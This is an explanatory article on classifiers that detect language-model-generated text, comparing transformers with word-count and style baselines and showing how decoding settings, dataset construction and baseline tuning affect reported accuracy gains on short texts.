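# Transformer and simple classifiers for detecting language-model text: what accuracy gains on short texts show

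## The detection task and the measures used to compare classifiers

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding, from a passage alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the model that wrote the machine texts in a dataset is called that dataset's generator. Researchers usually treat detection as binary classification. They collect passages of known origin, label each one human or machine, train a classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. The classifier may only count words and weigh the counts, or it may be a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Transformers usually score higher, but it is harder to establish how much higher and what the difference shows about human and machine writing, especially when the passages are short.

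Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) state the task in this two-label form in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, as do Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) in *Detecting the Machine*. The latter classify answers to questions but withhold the question from the classifier, because a detector in real use receives isolated snippets. Two labels do not fit every text, because people edit machine drafts and ask models to polish their own writing. According to *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), the right label depends on the use. One user wants to find any AI involvement, while another wants to find only texts in which most tokens come from a model, so the same passage can count as machine text for the first and human text for the second.

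Much of the text people want to check is short: tweets, comments, reviews and passages of up to about 50 words. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists product reviews, forum posts and public comments on proposed regulations among the kinds of writing that AI affects. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* that LinkedIn acted against such comments in November 2026. Cui (2026) reported in *Scrolling through ghosts* that GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, flagged over 18% of the social media posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. These figures include any human-written posts that the detector flagged by mistake.

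Short posts also give a detector little evidence. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied the detector Fast-DetectGPT to 223,775 Reddit comments and found that GPT-4o was the only language model it could reliably detect in them. One way around this problem is to score messages individually and then combine the results, as *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) did across users, topics and time windows to find coordinated campaigns.

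### How a generator picks its words

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; 100 tokens are roughly 70 to 75 English words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding strategy is the rule for choosing the next token from those probabilities.

Untruncated sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's unaltered probabilities. Tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable, but together they carry enough probability that the generator regularly picks one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed how the text then drifts into incoherence. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which the same paper introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities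 add up to at least p, so the set grows where many continuations are plausible and shrinks where one is obvious.

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities without removing any token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

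Suppose that a text so far reads "She poured herself a cup of" and that only five tokens can follow. The strategies then give these chances:

| Next token | Untruncated (T = 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 40% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 50% |
| coffee | 24% | 21.8% | 37.5% | 30% |
| water | 16% | 9.7% | 0 | 20% |
| milk | 12% | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| gin | 8% | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |

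A person may well write "gin". In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often people make such choices. They ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted the tokens that each strategy would have excluded. Top-k sampling excluded about 18% of the human tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50; nucleus sampling excluded 8% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.95. Truncated text therefore lacks some of the less predictable choices in human writing, and a classifier can learn to detect this absence even where a reader notices nothing odd. Ippolito and colleagues found that top-k texts were the hardest of their machine texts for human raters to recognise and the easiest for their automatic classifiers.

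Decoding settings still vary in recent datasets. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) generated its DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash texts at temperature 1 without truncation, but used temperature 0.7 and p = 0.8 for Qwen3-plus. Any accuracy figure therefore applies to a specific combination of generator and decoding strategy.

### Three families of detector

OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), sorts detectors into three groups that still cover most of the field.

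Word-count and style classifiers reduce a passage to a list of numbers, which a small statistical model then turns into a label. A word-count (bag-of-words) classifier uses only the frequency of each word or short word sequence. A style classifier uses measured traits of the writing. Baidya and colleagues compute 22 of these, including average sentence length, comma density and vocabulary variety.

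A transformer classifier is a network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that was first trained on a large body of text and then trained further on passages labelled as human-written or machine-written. It takes the sequence of tokens as input, so word order and context can affect the result.

Score-based detectors need no labelled training texts. They run a passage through a language model, compute a score from the probabilities the model gives the tokens, and compare the score with a threshold. The simplest score is the total probability of the passage. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use more elaborate scores, but both rely on the assumption that language models give lower probabilities to human text than to machine text.

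### Accuracy, error rates and AUC

Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector labels correctly. Suppose that three detectors each label the same 100 human and 100 machine texts, where "flagged" means labelled as machine-written:

| Detector | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 2 | 62 + 98 = 160 | 80% |
| B | 98 | 38 | 98 + 62 = 160 | 80% |
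| Flags every text | 100 | 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 50% |

A and B have equal accuracy but make mostly different kinds of errors. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of machine texts correctly flagged, which is 62% for A and 98% for B. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly flagged. It is 2% for A and 38% for B, so a school using B would wrongly suspect 38 of every 100 students who wrote their own work.

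The bottom row gives the majority-class rate, the accuracy a classifier would get by labelling every text with the more common class. This is 50% when the classes are the same size. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), for example, a pretrained transformer with no further training on the task labelled every sample as AI and scored 50%.

Always guessing the larger class is more accurate when the classes are unequal. On a set of 900 human and 100 machine texts, a rule that calls everything human is right 90% of the time. With the same error rates as before, A would score 94.4% on this set and B would score 65.6%, which is worse than calling everything human. For unequal classes, *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) therefore reports balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-positive rate and the share of human texts correctly identified as human. A and B each have a balanced accuracy of 80% on both sets.

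False positives also distort estimates of how much machine text there is. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, after correcting for the detector's error rates. Without the correction, the estimates were substantially higher for the years before commercial language models, when there was hardly any AI text.

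Most detectors output a score and label a text machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. A and B could be the same detector, with a high threshold in A and a low one in B. AUC compares detectors without depending on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If A and B are two points on one such curve, joining them to each other and to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.91.

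An AUC near zero means the scores separate the classes but in reverse order. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) produced such a case in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* by changing only the decoding strategy. On texts from a small Llama model, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.97 under nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 but only 0.02 at temperature 1.1, because the machine texts had become more surprising than the human ones.

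A good AUC does not guarantee a usable detector. *ARB* (2026) gives more weight to the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because false accusations do harm, and notes that this true-positive rate can be close to zero even when the AUC is respectable. A detector with sound scores can also fail because its threshold is wrong. One RoBERTa classifier in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) separated human from machine texts well by AUC, but caught only 48% of the machine texts in a new, short-form domain because the default threshold of 0.5 did not suit those texts.

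The choice of measure matters as soon as one classifier is set against another. The usual figure is the accuracy gain: the transformer's accuracy minus the baseline's on the same test texts, in percentage points. Ippolito and colleagues compared BERT with a word-count classifier on GPT-2 passages of 192 tokens:

| Decoding strategy | BERT accuracy | Word-count accuracy | Gain | BERT AUC | Word-count AUC |
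|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 88% | 79% | 9 points | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 81% | 60% | 21 points | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 20 points | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The gain is more than twice as large when the generator doesn't use top-k sampling, mainly because the word-count classifier is much less accurate on that text. BERT's accuracy is slightly higher on nucleus-sampled text than on untruncated text, but its AUC is slightly lower. On top-k text, BERT's AUC of 0.99 and accuracy of 88% imply that a different threshold would have given it a higher accuracy, and so a larger gain.

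### From the 2019 baseline to current comparisons

OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Its simple baseline was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on TF-IDF counts of single words and word pairs; TF-IDF raises the count of a word that few other texts contain. The human texts were web pages from WebText, the collection on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. Human and machine texts were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. Clark, Radford and Wu give the baseline's accuracy in the notes to OpenAI's detection code:

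| GPT-2 size (parameters) | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 88.29% | 96.79% |
| 345 million | 88.94% | 95.22% |
| 762 million | 77.16% | 94.43% |
| 1,542 million | 74.31% | 92.69% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, but mostly when it was sampled without truncation. A classifier based on word counts detected top-k text from even the largest model more than 90% of the time. Clark and colleagues attribute this partly to top-k text having too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. A detector that applied a threshold to the text's total probability did worse than the word-count classifier.

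Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the task and reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest GPT-2 model. That is about 20 points above the baseline's 74% on untruncated text, but only about two points above its 93% on top-k text. Neither comparison is quite fair, because OpenAI ran the two experiments separately and tested RoBERTa on long passages of 510 tokens. Both detectors were less accurate on shorter passages. The baseline's accuracy fell by about 15% on documents of 500 characters, and RoBERTa's exceeded 90% only when passages reached around 100 tokens.

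RoBERTa's result also depended on its training texts. A version trained on top-k output from the largest model labelled 99.1% of such texts correctly, but scored 50.2% on untruncated text from the same model, about the same as chance. A version trained on nucleus samples scored 94.4% on the untruncated texts and 96.4% on the top-k ones.

GPT-2 is small and weak by present standards, so 95% accuracy on its output predicts little about accuracy on a current model's. OpenAI had far less success four years later with the classifier described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). This was a language model trained further on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topics, with AI texts from a variety of models. On OpenAI's "challenge set", it caught 26% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. With equal numbers of each, those rates give an accuracy of 58.5%.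 OpenAI called the classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, which is longer than almost every tweet and most comments. It withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy.

The 2019 method is still in use, though the 2019 figures are out of date. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses RoBERTa with one added output layer as a strong baseline for newer detectors. *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) repeats the old comparison on newer texts, with different topics in the training and test data so that memorising topics doesn't help a classifier. TF-IDF with logistic regression reached 82.87% accuracy, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 88.11%, a gain of about five percentage points. A BiLSTM, an older, non-transformer neural network, reached 88.86%.

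## Choosing human and machine texts for a fair comparison

An accuracy gain compares two classifiers on one set of texts, so it is reliable only if the texts are well chosen. If the human and machine texts differ in some way unrelated to who wrote them, a classifier can learn that difference and score well without learning anything about machine writing. Such a difference rarely helps both classifiers equally. A classifier based on counts of each word uses vocabulary but not line breaks, while a transformer may use both, so a badly built dataset can shrink or inflate the gain.

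### Topic and source

Suppose the human texts in a dataset are football reports and the machine texts are recipes. A word-count classifier can separate them by words like "goal" and "oven". It will score close to 100%, so the transformer can't score much higher.

Real datasets usually have a milder form of this fault, in which the human texts come from a few websites and the machine texts straight from a generator. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, checked for it in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents by giving a classifier only the name of each document's source. The median AUC was 1.0. A classifier given the texts doesn't get the source's name, but it can learn the source's usual subjects and house style.

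The standard remedy is to pair each human text with a machine text generated from the same question or headline. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, built the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3) this way. For the English part, they gave ChatGPT 24,322 questions that people had already answered, drawn from Reddit, Wikipedia, and medical and financial datasets. The English part contains 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT.

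Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, favour datasets that pair human and machine texts because they keep topics consistent, but recommend using several prompts, since a detector can learn the quirks of a single one. Ippolito and colleagues found that giving GPT-2 even one starting word affects detection. In *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on ChatGPT's answers to a plain prompt and tested it on answers to a prompt ending "Explain like I am five". It scored an F1 of 0.64, where F1 combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and 1 is perfect. Training on the "five" answers and testing on the plain ones gave 0.89. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the "five" answers being closer to human writing, which gave the detector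 fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

Pairing texts matches their topics but not the circumstances in which they were written. Many human answers in HC3 are Reddit posts, full of slang and abbreviations, so a detector trained on them may partly learn to recognise Reddit's style. Giveaway phrases, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's answers or "Hmm" in people's, don't explain RoBERTa's accuracy on full answers. When Guo and colleagues deleted every sentence containing one, its F1 fell only from 99.82% to 99.79%. The circumstances also matter for machine text. When Kirichenko had the same models do the same tasks under differently worded instructions, the scores from all four detection methods shifted, three towards "human" and one towards "machine".

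### Length

ChatGPT usually writes more than people do in answer to the same question. Guo and colleagues sampled one human and one ChatGPT answer per question in HC3 and found these average lengths in words:

| Questions | Human | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, "Explain like I'm five" | 134.2 | 194.8 |
| General questions | 35.1 | 131.7 |
| Computer science, from Wikipedia | 229.3 | 208.3 |
| Medicine | 93.0 | 209.6 |
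| Finance | 202.1 | 226.0 |
| All | 142.5 | 198.1 |

The length gap between human and ChatGPT answers is widest where the human answers are short. A sample of only the HC3 texts under 50 words would probably contain many human answers and few from ChatGPT.

Detectors learn the difference in length between human and machine texts. Xu and colleagues trained one detector on ChatGPT reviews written to a stated length of 50, 100 or 200 words, and another on reviews written with no stated length, which ran much longer than human reviews. The second detector tended to label short ChatGPT reviews as human. Stating a length in the prompt greatly reduced this problem. Fraser and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which detectors mistake long human texts for machine ones. A detector that relied on length would make both errors.

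Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a simple geometric model. Give each text two coordinates: x for how machine-like its style is, and y for something irrelevant, such as its length. Human texts scatter around the point (0, 0) and machine texts around (a, b), with the same spread in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the classifier with the fewest errors draws a straight line midway between the two centres. It labels a text machine-written when

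ax + by > (a² + b²) / 2

Suppose a = 2 and b = 4, so the machine texts in the training data differ from the human texts more in length than in style. A new machine text with typical machine style but typical human length lies at (2, 0). The left side is 4 and the right side is 10, so the classifier labels the text human. If lengths had been matched in training, b would be 0. The left side would still be 4, but the right side would be 2, so the classifier would correctly label the text as machine-written.

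In some datasets, machine texts are shorter on average than human ones. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) lists average lengths for 17 datasets. In M4, a widely used multilingual collection, machine texts average 1,588 characters and human texts 3,162. In TweepFake, a collection of tweets, machine texts average 104 characters and human texts 118. A detector for Kazakh in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) treated short length as a sign of machine writing and wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts. Training it on human and machine texts of matched length, including some short excerpts of both, reduced that rate to 13.2%.

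The most thorough way to match lengths is to set a word target in the prompt and trim afterwards. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) asks the generator for a set number of words, then cuts both texts in each pair to the token count of the shorter one. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cuts essays to at most 320 words to fit the detectors' input limit, but such a cap leaves any length differences among shorter essays. For research on short texts, it is better to request short texts and trim only the excess, because the first 50 words of a 200-word answer are an introduction, which may read quite differently from a complete 50-word answer.

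Length matching also needs checking. Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer in HC3 with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of its own. This removed only about 1% of the texts, from 46,726 to 46,210, which seems too few given the length gaps in the table above. Comparing the two classes' lengths after matching would show whether it worked.

### Formatting

Formatting can distinguish human from machine texts even when topic and length don't. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts. They trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, but not on the words. On three collections of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, this classifier outscored all three standard detectors they first tried.

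The reason was that the human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, about one every 76 characters, while the machine abstracts had none. In the SemEval-2024 collection, checking for a double space was enough to classify texts with 99% accuracy.

This fault changes the apparent value of a transformer completely. The figures below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes:

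| arXiv collection | Surface features | TF-IDF word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.916 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa scores 8 to 12 points higher than the word-count classifier, while DeBERTa, also a transformer, scores 14 to 23 points lower. The difference comes mainly from their tokenizers, which split text into tokens. RoBERTa's keeps line breaks and double spaces, while DeBERTa's discards them. A researcher who had tested only RoBERTa might have attributed its higher score to an understanding of context.

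Normalising the texts before training removes the formatting cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy collapsed each run of spaces and line breaks into a single space and replaced curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. Before this step, RoBERTa models trained on the arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on four collections without the formatting fault, the score a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Afterwards they averaged 0.652. Normalising barely changed the surface classifier's score on the other seven collections. In those of the seven that consist of abstracts, the main cue was average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy consider a real difference in style.

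Chatbots add their own formatting, so *MAGA-Bench* strips repeated titles, bullet points, bold markers and heading symbols from machine-written encyclopedia articles to match the human ones. Human and machine texts should be cleaned the same way, because cleaning alone can change a detector's verdict. In one of Kirichenko's tests, changing how the software handled emphasis markers left the text identical but moved the boundary between heading and prose, and the verdict went from a confident "machine" to "human".

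### Topics shared by training and test texts

A dataset can be well matched in all these respects and still give inflated scores if the same topics appear in training and test. Suppose a generator's essays on driverless cars often mention "sensors" and students' essays don't. A classifier that learns this difference will score higher on a random split, which puts essays on driverless cars in both training and test, but the word won't help it detect machine texts on other topics.

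Student essays are especially likely to share prompts across training and test sets. PERSUADE 2.0, a common source of human essays, has over 25,000 essays on 15 prompts, according to *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*. If 80% of them are randomly assigned to training, each test essay has on average more than a thousand training essays on the same prompt.

Researchers can both detect and fix the fault by putting each topic entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If the fault is present, accuracy drops sharply compared with a random split. In paired datasets, both answers to a question should also stay in the same set. Baidya and colleagues treated every answer as an independent text, so a question's human answer could be in the training set and its ChatGPT answer in the test set. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* guards against copied passages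 by removing any training text that shares 30 consecutive tokens with a test text. Near-duplicates may matter less than topics. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiments, keeping near-duplicates in the same set lowered RoBERTa's macro-F1 by only 0.005.

Texts with different topic labels can still overlap in topic. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) describes a fan fiction dataset for a related task, deciding whether two texts have the same author. In that dataset, topics with different labels shared names and keywords across the training and test sets. Such overlap can lead researchers to pick the wrong model, because the model that benefits most from the overlap may not do best on new topics.

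### An audit of one comparison

*AI Generated Text Detection*, by Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues, addresses the topic problem and makes a strong claim about transformers. It merges HC3 with DAIGT v2, a public collection of about 44,800 essays, 61% written by humans and the rest by various language models. The same compiler's earlier collection, *thedrcat daigt proper train dataset* (2023), combined PERSUADE essays with output from ChatGPT, Llama and Falcon.

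The merged set has 124,195 texts on 20 topics, but the stated sizes of its two parts, about 74,000 and 44,800, add up to about 5,000 fewer. Amangeldi and colleagues also describe HC3 as half human and half ChatGPT, whereas Guo and colleagues count more than twice as many human answers as ChatGPT answers.

Amangeldi and colleagues first split the texts at random and found that even logistic regression scored too well, because it had learned topic vocabulary. They then assigned five whole topics to training (85,897 texts), eight to validation, for choosing between versions of a model (24,987), and seven to the test (13,311). Besides the accuracies given earlier, their published error counts yield the error rates and balanced accuracy of the three classifiers:

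| Classifier | Accuracy | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "human" | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 82.87% | 82.1% | 16.9% | 82.6% |
| BiLSTM | 88.86% | 82.1% | 8.6% | 86.7% |
| DistilBERT | 88.11% | 92.4% | 13.5% | 89.5% |

From these results they conclude that modelling context is "far superior" to using lexical features, that is, the words alone.

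The random split inflates scores, so the topic split is more trustworthy, but it has only seven test topics. DistilBERT scored about 95% on the validation topics and 88% on the test topics, so changing the topics affected its accuracy by more than the five-point gap between it and the baseline. The test texts also differ from the training texts in format as well as topic, since most training texts are answers to questions, while most test topics are essay topics. Three of HC3's five English sources are in training, leaving at most two for the test set, so at least five of the seven test topics must be essay topics.

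The baseline's accuracy was 99.22% on its training texts but 82.87% on the test texts. It had memorised the vocabulary of five topics, and its tuning may have encouraged this. Amangeldi and colleagues chose its settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and checks on the rest. Unless the parts keep topics separate, this favours settings that work on familiar topics. For the networks, however, they chose the best version of each by its accuracy on the validation topics. If they had tuned the baseline the same way, it might have scored higher on the test texts, and the gain would then be smaller.

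Human texts make up 73% of the test set, so the baseline's 82.87% is only ten points better than always answering "human". All three accuracies are therefore less impressive than they look. This doesn't weaken the case for DistilBERT over the baseline, because its lead grows from five points to about seven in balanced accuracy, where it also overtakes the BiLSTM.

Removing common words such as "the" and "of" from the baseline is a more serious problem for the claim. These words depend little on a text's topic but can reflect its style, so the baseline lost features that might have carried over to new topics and kept topic words that would not. The description of the two networks doesn't mention this step, so part of their lead may come from common words, which a word-count classifier can also use.

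The BiLSTM's result is evidence against any explanation that depends on transformers or pretraining. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions. This one began with no knowledge of English, yet it was slightly more accurate than DistilBERT. Since both networks take word order into account, context may well explain some of their lead over the word-count classifier. But they may also have benefited from differences in text length, which the described cleaning did not remove and which TF-IDF, in its usual form, largely hides by rescaling each text. A lead of five or six points of accuracy over a handicapped word-count classifier, on seven topics, is not enough to show that context is far superior.

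### A checklist for published datasets

- Count the human and machine texts for each source and topic. Every source should supply both classes, or each human text should have a machine counterpart on the same subject.
- See how many prompts and generators produced the machine texts, and whether the human texts come from more than one kind of writer.
- Compare the lengths of the two classes after any matching or trimming, and do so within each topic.
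- Train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and spacing alone. If it does well, normalise the formatting and try again; whatever remains may be a real difference in style.
- Make sure that no topic, question or copied passage appears in both training and test, and look for the score on a random split as a comparison.
- Work out what always guessing the larger class would score.
- Check that the baseline had access to the same words as the transformer, and that the researchers tuned both on topics outside the training set.

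## Building a strong word-count baseline

The accuracy gain is the transformer's accuracy minus the baseline's, so a poorly tuned baseline increases it just as a better transformer does. A good word-count classifier is easy to build and trains in minutes on an ordinary computer. But several of its settings, including some software library defaults, discard information that could help it classify texts.

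### From a passage to a probability

A word-count classifier starts with a vocabulary, usually the words that occur in the training texts. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) sets the number for a word to

count of the word in the passage × ln(N / df)

where N is the number of training texts and df is the number of them that contain the word. Suppose that there are 1,000 training texts, of which 20 contain "delightful" and 900 contain "the". One occurrence of "delightful" is then worth ln(1000/20) = 3.91, and one occurrence of "the" is worth ln(1000/900) = 0.11.

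Logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum z into a probability that the text is machine-written:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A positive weight counts towards "machine" and a negative weight towards "human". If "delightful" has a weight of 0.6, the intercept is −1 and every other word in the passage has a weight of zero, one occurrence of "delightful" gives z = −1 + 0.6 × 3.91 = 1.35, or a probability of about 0.79 that the text is machine-written. That probability is 0.27 without the word (z = −1) and 0.98 with two occurrences.

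Training adjusts the weights and the intercept to make the total penalty as small as possible. Each machine text adds −ln(p) to the total and each human text adds −ln(1 − p), so a confident mistake adds far more than a hesitant one.

Libraries change the basic formula in two ways. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recruitment software, uses a common smoothed version, ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1, which gives these values in the example:

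| Word | Training texts containing it | Basic value | Smoothed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delightful" | 20 | 3.91 | 4.86 |
| "the" | 900 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| A word in every text | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

The change makes common words much more useful. One "delightful" counts as much as 37 occurrences of "the" under the basic formula, but about four under the smoothed one.

The second change is normalisation. The library divides all of a passage's values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long passages don't get larger values just because they have more words. Suppose "delightful" appears once in a passage of ten different words and the other nine have a smoothed value of 2 each. After normalisation, "delightful" is worth 0.63. In a passage of 100 different words, with 99 others at 2, it is worth 0.24. A single word therefore has much more influence on the verdict in a short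 text, whether it is real evidence or an accident of topic. (Normalised values are smaller, so the trained weights come out larger than the 0.6 used above.)

Short texts also give the classifier few nonzero word counts. A ten-word text has at most ten, out of a vocabulary of thousands, and fewer if it repeats a word or uses one that never occurred in training. If the weights on those words are all close to zero, the output depends almost entirely on the intercept, and the classifier gives nearly the same answer for every such text.

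### Choices that strengthen or weaken the baseline

Deleting common words is an easy way to weaken a baseline, and the 2026 comparison audited in the previous section did this. Standard lists of words to delete include pronouns, but OpenAI attributed part of its 2019 baseline's success to GPT-2's overuse of pronouns. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which classifies descriptions of software flaws, keeps common words in its TF-IDF baseline because "not" or "without" can change a description's meaning.

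By default, the TF-IDF tool in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, lowercases text and ignores punctuation and one-letter words. It therefore does not count "I", which is a serious loss in reviews and comments, where people often write about themselves.

Adding word pairs gives the classifier some local word order. "To" and "note" are ordinary words, but "to note" may be much more typical of one class than of the other. Pairs also make the vocabulary far larger, and most of its entries are rare. The study of software flaws limits the vocabulary by ignoring any word or pair found in only one training text and keeping at most 50,000 entries. It also replaces each count with 1 + ln(count), so a second occurrence adds 0.69 instead of 1. Pairs help less in short texts, since a ten-word text has only nine and many of them will not be in the classifier's vocabulary.

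A short text contains more character sequences than words. A ten-word passage with five letters per word has 59 characters including spaces, and so 57 overlapping sequences of three characters. The misspelling "delightfull" is an unknown word to a word-count classifier, but it shares most of its character sequences with "delightful". Character sequences also capture word endings, contractions and punctuation. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, therefore counts both word and character sequences in the simple classifier within a larger detector. Because character sequences also record double spaces and odd quotation marks, the classifier could learn formatting differences unless the human and model texts are formatted the same way first.

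Vocabulary size is another decision. Larson (2025), in *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM*, deliberately used only 40 words and word pairs and 15 punctuation features. The organisers' baseline in the same contest used 1,000 features, scored higher, and wrongly flagged 10.6% of human texts, against 23.4% for Larson's classifier. The two also differed in the type of decision boundary they could draw, so the number of features may not explain the whole gap.

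The organisers' baseline was a linear support vector machine (SVM), the main alternative to logistic regression. Both add up weighted features, but they learn the weights differently. Logistic regression assigns at least a small penalty to every training text, while an SVM assigns none to a text that is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so borderline texts determine the SVM's weights. An SVM's score isn't a probability, but Platt scaling can convert it into one by fitting a logistic curve to the scores of texts with known labels. The choice between the two methods usually matters less than the choice of features.

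Regularisation matters more. Suppose "Saskatoon" occurs in one training text, which happens to be machine-written. Raising the word's weight always reduces the penalty for that text, so an unrestrained classifier would treat "Saskatoon" as near-proof of machine writing. Regularisation adds a cost for large weights. In its most common form, training minimises

C × (total penalty for the training texts) + ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

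Raising C allows larger weights, which lets the classifier fit the training texts more closely. Regularisation also makes the scale of the TF-IDF values matter. Without it, the classifier could make up for the tiny value of "the" with a huge weight, but the penalty on squared weights discourages that. The basic formula therefore comes close to deleting common words even when they stay in the vocabulary.

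The right value of C depends on the data. The study of software flaws tries 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and keeps the value with the highest accuracy on validation texts. For detection, the validation texts should cover topics missing from the training texts.

For short texts, a sensible starting point is logistic regression on single words (including one-letter words), word pairs and sequences of three to five characters. This baseline uses smoothed feature values, keeps stop words, and sets the regularization strength C using texts on topics absent from the training data. Reporting a second version without character sequences is also useful, because the difference between the two results shows how much the classifier gains from spelling, punctuation and word endings.

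### Style features

A word-count classifier can do nothing with a word it has never met, but the word is still a noun or a verb, has a certain length and belongs to a sentence. Style features use that information. Condrey's detector computes 44 of them, including:

- sentence length and how much it varies
- the variety of the vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once
- readability formulas
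- the density of punctuation, quotation marks and contractions
- how well the text compresses, since predictable text takes up less space

Parts of speech are another common choice. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, and the classifier uses the frequency of each label.

Accuracy varies widely between studies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cites earlier results ranging from 81% to 98%. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a linear classifier using only style features exceeded 90% accuracy on texts from every generator tested except GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, where it averaged 79.45%.

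Many style features are averages, and these become unstable when there is little to average. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A ten-word sentence with 15 syllables has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.0. Replacing "good" with "exceptional" adds three syllables and raises the grade to 9.6. In a 200-word text with the same averages, the same replacement raises it by less than 0.2. Some other features are useless on very short texts. A one-sentence comment has no variation in sentence length, and nearly every word in a ten-word text occurs only once, whether a person or a model wrote it.

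Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, tested style features on texts of about ten sentences. Their human texts were the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles, mostly from before ChatGPT. They gave six language models only the title of each article and asked for a description in ten sentences. The Wikipedia texts averaged 243 words and punctuation marks, several times the length of a tweet or a typical comment.

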